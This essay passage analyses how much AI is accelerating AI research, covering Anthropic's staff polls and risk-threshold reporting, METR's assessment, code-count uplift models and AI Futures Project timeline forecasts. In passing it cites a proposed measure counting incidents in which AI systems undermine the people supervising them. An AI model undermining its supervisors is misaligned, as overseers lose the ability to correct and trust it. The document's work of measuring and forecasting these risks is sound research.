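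The assessment distinguished how much AI speeds up individual staff from how much it speeds up Anthropic's research as a whole. In informal Slack polls, where people voted with emoji, Anthropic's staff said on average that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR regarded this as very loose evidence. Even if the figure is right, Anthropic's overall progress could be only twice as fast, because research is also limited by computing power and by its slowest steps. A forecaster who takes 12 as the speed of Anthropic's progress would greatly overestimate it.

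METR did not settle whether gains on well-specified tasks carry over to open-ended research. It reports that AI still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic withdrew partway through a planned check of how it divided computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached a conclusion.

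### The twofold threshold

Fundraising and reputation give AI companies reason to publish high figures. OpenAI repeated its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in an essay about what customers can achieve by spending more on AI. Safety rules can give companies reason to publish low figures, as Anthropic's scaling policy does. The policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". By Cotra's summary, Anthropic reaches the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. The cause must also plausibly be AI automating the research, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

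In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic publicly stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa reports that it gave a central estimate of just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called it "plausible" that the company's overall speedup exceeded 2. METR calculated that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

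The public wording accurately reflected the company's central estimate, but the company's range fell on both sides of its own threshold, and it published only the side that had no consequences. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

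By November Anthropic had changed its message, saying in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Such filings have their own bias towards warning of risks, because investors can sue a company that fails to disclose one. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

She may be right, but the published figures aren't enough to settle the matter. The estimate of 1.9 could be 1.1 or 2.9 under another method, so it doesn't show whether the company is above or below 2. The baseline is also debatable. METR compares recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which included a fairly slow stretch for Anthropic, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate. This makes METR's ratio too high for applying the policy. But Claude was already writing some of Anthropic's code in 2025, so part of METR's comparison period may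 include help from AI, which would make the ratio too low. The index also covers well-specified tasks, whereas the policy refers to overall progress.

If a threshold is this open to interpretation, the company it is supposed to constrain can decide whether it has been crossed. Anthropic could remove most of this ambiguity by specifying in advance the index, the models to include, the baseline dates and the method of fitting the lines, as the benefits office did when it gave its dated plan to an outsider. It could also publish its range whenever the range includes 2. Readers should treat a figure that a laboratory reports as slightly below one of its own safety thresholds as more likely to be too low than the same figure in a sales document.

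### Common measures

OpenAI says the law should require it and other developers to track publicly how close they are to recursive self-improvement. Their figures would be comparable only if they counted the same things. OpenAI has sorted its agents' work using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It found that high-level planning accounted for very little of the text its agents produced. This probably understates the agents' part in planning, because a decision to drop a project takes one sentence and the code for an experiment takes thousands of lines. Researchers' hours in each phase would be a better unit.

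Alan Chan and colleagues' *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a wider set of measures, including how researchers divide their time, how much research spending goes on computing rather than people, and incidents in which AI systems undermine the people supervising them. Spending shares come from accounts, so they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the tools. But computing's share could grow simply because a company buys more chips, so it needs to appear alongside the time records.

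Chan and colleagues also want to know whether automation speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety. Answering this would require the breakdown of computing power that Anthropic declined to have checked. An auditor could verify such a breakdown and publish only the percentages, which would reveal little about how to train a model.

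## Using these figures in AI forecasts

Forecasters use figures for researcher uplift to estimate how quickly AI will help build better AI, and figures for the time AI saves on particular tasks to estimate how much an economy will grow. Exaggerated figures lead to forecast dates that are too early or growth rates that are too high, though the models' calculations can shrink or enlarge the error.

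### Growth forecasts built on time savings

The economist Daron Acemoglu published a cautious forecast, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, in 2024. It relies on a standard approximation, in which the economy's gain equals the share of its work that AI takes on multiplied by the average saving on that work. Acemoglu estimated that AI could affect about 20 per cent of work, weighted by wages, and that using it would pay within ten years in 23 per cent of those cases. That makes 4.6 per cent of all work. For the saving, Acemoglu averaged two studies, of professional writing and customer support, and got 27 per cent of labour costs. Labour accounts for a little over half the cost of the work, so the overall saving is about 14.4 per cent:

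0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66 per cent over ten years

Tamkin and McCrory's estimate for Anthropic, in which Claude does 11 per cent of work five times faster, has the same structure with a logarithm added:

0.11 × ln(5) = 0.177, or about 1.8 percentage points a year for ten years

The second forecast is about 27 times the first, mainly because it assumes a larger saving on each task. Acemoglu took his figure for the saving from studies of people at work. Tamkin and McCrory had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and the conversations they analysed don't show how long users spent checking the results afterwards.

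In January 2026 Anthropic adjusted the estimate to account for tasks that Claude fails at, which lowered it from 1.8 to between 1.0 and 1.2 percentage points a year. As a rough check, if Claude succeeds two-thirds of the time and a failed attempt saves nothing, 1.8 becomes 1.2. Failed attempts also waste some time, so 1.2 is slightly too high.

Some omissions, however, bias these forecasts downward. Acemoglu's savings estimates are based on tools that are now several generations old, and neither forecast accounts for the possibility that AI speeds up research itself.

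### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

Models of AI research need a number for how much AI helps a researcher. The companies publish polls and code counts instead, so somebody has to convert them. Kwa did this in July 2026 for Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per person. The calculation uses a production function, a formula that turns quantities of different kinds of work into a total value:

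value = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at a half, the middle of what people consider reasonable when asked, and assumes that AI helps with nothing except code. The result is the time-share rule again:

researcher uplift = 8^0.5 = 2.83

The time-share rule assumes that code can replace other work moderately well. Kwa also tried a more general formula, with a number σ for how easily one replaces the other. When σ is large, they are close substitutes, but when it is close to zero, extra code is useless without more of everything else.

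| σ | How many times faster people must be coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (time-share rule) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

Kwa's estimate of the uplift hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work, although Cunningham's similar table for a known speed-up ranged from 9 to 40 per cent. The estimates differ in this way because Kwa starts from the amount of code people produced, which already reflects how they rearranged their time. If code is a poor substitute for other work, people who can code faster will spend less time coding. They must then code 23 times faster to produce eight times as much, and they gain by having more time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they will code nearly all day and can produce that much with a speed-up of less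 than five times.

The match is this close partly by luck. For small changes in σ, the effect on uplift is roughly:

change in ln(uplift) = β(1 − β) × [(ln M)² ÷ 2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

M is the number of times more code people produce. The part in square brackets is zero when ln M is 2, or M is about 7.4, and Anthropic's 8 happens to be close. If M rose to 30, the same model would give an uplift of 3.5 to 8.5 as σ goes from 0.5 to 2. The method will therefore become less reliable if M keeps rising, and Kwa thought M might already have passed 10 by the end of June.

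The share of time spent coding matters much more. The uplift is 1.9 if researchers spent 30 per cent of their time on code before AI, and 4.3 if they spent 70 per cent. Kwa is very unsure of this share. A company could settle it with old time records, if it has any.

### Why 2.8 could be wrong

The calculation treats every new line as equal to an old one. Kwa gives three plausible ways this could make the result too high.

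The first is wordier code. In METR's early trial, developers wrote 1.83 times as many lines with AI, according to the middle estimate. If Anthropic's code is padded to the same extent, useful code has risen 4.4 times and the uplift is 2.1. Kwa doubts that padding explains much more than this. Anthropic's count was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and then rose to 5.8 times and later 8.0 times. The newer models don't seem much wordier than the ones they replaced, so most of the later rise should be useful code.

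However, some of that real code may be barely useful. Kwa mentions colleagues at METR who redid a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check, but argues that such work can't be worthless, because people could have spent the time on something else. If AI makes it 25 times faster, it should be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as ordinary code that would take as long to write by hand.

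That argument fails if people write code because they enjoy it, which is Kwa's third reason. The distortion from enjoyment probably grows as the tools improve, whereas padding multiplies the count by a fairly steady amount.

Kwa also tried a version in which AI speeds up routine code much more than important code. It gave an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7 without padding and 1.8 to 2.1 with it. But the basic calculation assumes that AI doesn't help with reading, planning or writing up results. If AI makes those 1.3 times faster, the uplift rises from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa settles on about 2.5.

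Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, who worked on both of its developer trials, accepts that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa reads too much into a single measure. Rush points out that if code is 1.5 times wordier and about half of it has very little value, real code has risen only about 2.5 times, which would make the uplift about 1.6. Rush is also more worried than Kwa about which employees Anthropic counts. Kwa presents the conclusion as a personal opinion and notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

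### From researcher uplift to research speed-up

Researchers also need computing power to run experiments, so making them faster speeds up research by a smaller amount. Kwa borrows a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, with the same exponents that Tadepalli used to explain Anthropic's acceleration:

research speed-up = researcher uplift^0.55 × extra computing power^0.45

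A forecaster who wants only AI's contribution leaves the computing power out:

2.83^0.55 = 1.77

The table applies this to several starting points. The last column shows how long a company would take to do work that would have taken ten years at the old pace, if the speed-up never changed.

| Starting point | Researcher uplift | Research speed-up | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code count, with Rush's discounts | 1.6 | 1.3 | 7.7 |
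| Code count, 1.83 times wordier | 2.1 | 1.5 | 6.7 |
| Code count as published | 2.8 | 1.77 | 5.6 |
| Staff poll | 4 | 2.1 | 4.7 |

The exponent makes differences in speed-up smaller than differences in uplift. The poll's uplift figure is 2.5 times Rush's, but the resulting speed-ups differ by a factor of only 1.6. Even so, the choice of starting point moves the forecast date by three years.

The exponent is itself a guess. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, said that doubling the company's overall pace would take an uplift of around 40 times, about ten times what it had observed. That implies an exponent of about 0.19, which means the poll's fourfold gain makes research only 1.3 times as fast. Anthropic may have meant something looser by "uplift" than Greenblatt does, in which case the two exponents aren't comparable.

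Any fixed exponent also assumes that labour and computing power can replace each other moderately well. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, the two were good substitutes. In another, which accounted for the growing size of the most important experiments, research needed both in nearly fixed proportions.

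For an uplift of 2.8, the choice of σ for labour and computing power makes a modest difference. The speed-up is about 1.55 if σ is 0.5 and about 1.9 if it is 2. For an uplift of 10, the speed-ups are 2.0 and 4.8. Today's figures therefore provide little evidence about which value is right, although forecasts for the next few years depend heavily on it.

Forecasts also depend on what "uplift" means. Kwa's figure is equivalent to every researcher working 2.8 times as fast. That is more useful than having 2.8 times as many researchers, because a large team duplicates work and has to wait for results. A company running hundreds of agents may have gained something closer to a bigger team. If a poll asks only about "output", the forecaster can't tell which kind of gain the staff meant, and treating a bigger team as a faster one makes the forecast too early.

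### When the speed-up itself grows

The last column of the table assumes that AI stops improving as a research tool. If the speed-up instead rises by 20 per cent a year, the range narrows from 4.7–7.7 years to 3.4–4.8 years. If it doubles every year, the range is 2.1–2.7 years. When AI progress speeds up further progress like this, the forecast depends less on the initial speed-up and more on how fast it grows.

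The growth rate depends on a loop in which better models speed up research and faster research produces better models. If each 10 per cent improvement in models causes enough extra research to improve them by a further 5 per cent, which causes a further 2.5 per cent, and so on, the total is 20 per cent and the process dies down. If each 10 per cent causes another 10 or more, it keeps going by itself. METR (2026) summarises a paper in which two of its economists and seven others break this loop into separate links. The least certain link, and the one where researcher uplift matters, is the effect of better models on the rate of improvement in training methods. The economists describe their numbers as a very loose first draft. They list several bottlenecks that could end an acceleration early, such as data and computing power, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

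### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The best-known forecasts that use uplift come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. *AI 2027* estimated that AI was making research 1.13 times as fast that month. The group had asked a few current and former AI researchers for their estimates. Most said between 1.05 and 1.3, and one said 2. The group leaned towards the lower end, partly because it thought people forget how much research depends on computing power.

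In November 2025 Anthropic reported that staff who used Claude Opus 4.5 heavily estimated their uplift at a median of 2 times and a mean of more than 3 times. Hjalmar Wijk, a researcher at METR, suspected that these figures were inflated, and wrote that, taken at face value, they went beyond even the most aggressive scenarios.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75 per cent. They also lowered their estimate of what uplift had been when the scenario began. In April, however, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human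 software engineers than stop using AI to write code. One reason for the change was that Kokotajlo lowered the bar for reaching it after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6.

Until then the model had relied on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added coding uplift and company revenue as alternative inputs, and gave uplift the most weight. They explain the idea with a simple model, in which the part of uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's inputs were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder:

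5 × log₂[(20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)] = 21 months, or May 2028

If uplift in August was really 1.5, the date is one doubling, or 5 months, later. If it was 3, the date is 5 months earlier. The doubling time has a larger effect. The wait is 15 months with a doubling time of 3.5 months, and 34 months with a doubling time of 8.

The group's final forecasts combined all three inputs with the forecasters' judgement. Their medians for the Automated Coder were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Brendan Halstead) and January 2030 (Eli Lifland). Lifland's range ran from mid-2027 to 2070, which suggests that the inputs leave the date very uncertain.

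Less than three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the forecasts again. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated from this assessment that AI progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7. Even the August model with the most aggressive settings had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 per cent. The forecasters all now expect that, if nobody deliberately slows development, a company will probably have AI researchers in 2027 that it would choose over the best human team working without AI.

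A surprise that large can mean that the model was wrong or that the measurement was. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7. The forecaster also thinks METR would report one 80 per cent of the time if it were real and 10 per cent of the time if it weren't:

(0.04 × 0.8) ÷ (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25 per cent

If the chance of a false report is 2 per cent, the answer is 63 per cent. METR's result varied so much with the method that the chance of a false report can't be very small. But the 4 per cent starting figure came from a model that its own authors never fully trusted, and a higher one would justify more of the change.

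### Putting a self-reported figure into a forecast

A forecaster who has only a survey should first convert speed into value. With the 0.55 exponent, the median speed uplift of 3 in METR's 2026 survey implies a research speed-up of 1.8, so ten years' work would take 5.5 years. The value figures of 1.4 to 2 imply a research speed-up of 1.2 to 1.5, so the same work would take 6.8 to 8.3 years. Using the speed figure by mistake would make the forecast one to three years too early, even if every survey answer were accurate.

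The range should also be wider than the survey's margin of error, because each step in the calculation adds uncertainty. In Kwa's calculation, suppose coding took between 30 and 70 per cent of researchers' time, useful code rose between 4.4 and 8 times, and the exponent on labour is between 0.4 and 0.7. The lowest values give a research speed-up of 1.2 and the highest give 2.8. All three are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction, so a forecaster can draw each one at random from its range many times and use the spread of results. The AI Futures Model does this, with a range for each parameter.

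Several figures from one company should count as roughly one piece of evidence. Anthropic's code count, staff poll and automation figures all describe the same people using the same tools, and the company chose what to release. In November Lifland and colleagues used several simple methods, which mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. One extended Anthropic's staff estimates of uplift, another extended its graph of how much research Claude does, and others relied on METR's assessment of the same company. If Anthropic is unusual, all of these dates are wrong for the same reason. In August the group had been struck that their three inputs gave similar dates, but acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views and that Lifland had seen some results before choosing inputs.

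When a measure stays the same, its trend is usually more reliable than its level, because constant exaggeration cancels out. The AI Futures Project applied this argument to Anthropic's staff surveys, which went from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 doubled about every 2 months. The group lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of the long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

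The argument fails if exaggeration grows, as it might when a company is excited about a new model. Suppose the first survey was accurate but the true figure at the second was 1.7, Greenblatt's private estimate for AI research labour. The doubling time is then 4.7 months, and the simple model's date is about a year later than with a doubling time of 2 months. The argument also fails if the respondents change. The 2x figure from November 2025 came from heavy users and the 4x figure from March 2026 came from research staff more generally, so the difference between them doesn't show a trend. Rewording the question causes the same problem, and forecasters can't check for that unless the company publishes the wording.

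The last check is whether outcomes changed as the input implies. If AI doubled the speed of research in the spring, models released some months later should improve faster than the old trend. They did at Anthropic, and METR's estimate of AI's contribution, about 1.7, is close to the 1.77 from Kwa's calculation. METR's benchmark scores don't depend on the code count, so this is better support than another survey would be. But Kwa's figure is for the second quarter of 2026 and METR's is for October, so the match is weaker than it looks. If uplift kept rising over the summer, the code count should have implied more than 1.77 by October.

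Faster progress can also have other causes. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability, but reasoning models were the likely cause. Benchmarks are also a limited measure of useful work. METR's *Notes* describe a study in which software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI code changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

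### The case against heavy discounts

The main argument against using METR's 2025 trial to cut every self-reported figure to almost nothing is that experiments lag behind the tools. Kokotajlo's lower limit for coding uplift in August 2026, 1.04, came from an experiment that had begun a year earlier and that METR itself thought was biased downwards.

The lag can matter a great deal if uplift is growing quickly. Suppose an experiment measures an uplift of 1.1, and a forecaster uses the result 15 months after the tools came out. If the part above 1 doubles every 5 months, it has doubled three times:

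1 + (0.1 × 2³) = 1.8

Even if the experiment's result was accurate, it could understate the current gain eightfold. However, the 5-month doubling time comes largely from the same self-reports the forecaster was trying to avoid. METR's pilot comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, a model only a few months older, offers some independent support, but it covered only one task.

Weak evidence for a large productivity gain isn't evidence that the gain is small. METR gave little weight to the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, but it also faulted the company for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI automates all of it. The AI Futures Project's record since April 2026 suggests a similar mistake. It discounted staff estimates, chose a slower doubling time than the surveys implied, and was then surprised by how fast Anthropic was moving.

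That is only one case, and it depends on METR's estimate being right. The acceleration might also run into limits that neither the surveys nor the benchmarks show yet. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic removed much of the evidence on bottlenecks, and it says that people's capacity to review code has already become a bottleneck.

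A forecaster can deal with the lag by noting the date of the tools each input describes. A 2025 experiment can then set the starting point for that year, and later surveys, code counts and benchmark scores can suggest how far to move it. If the adjusted estimate for today is still far below what staff report, the forecaster should run the model with both figures and publish both forecast dates.
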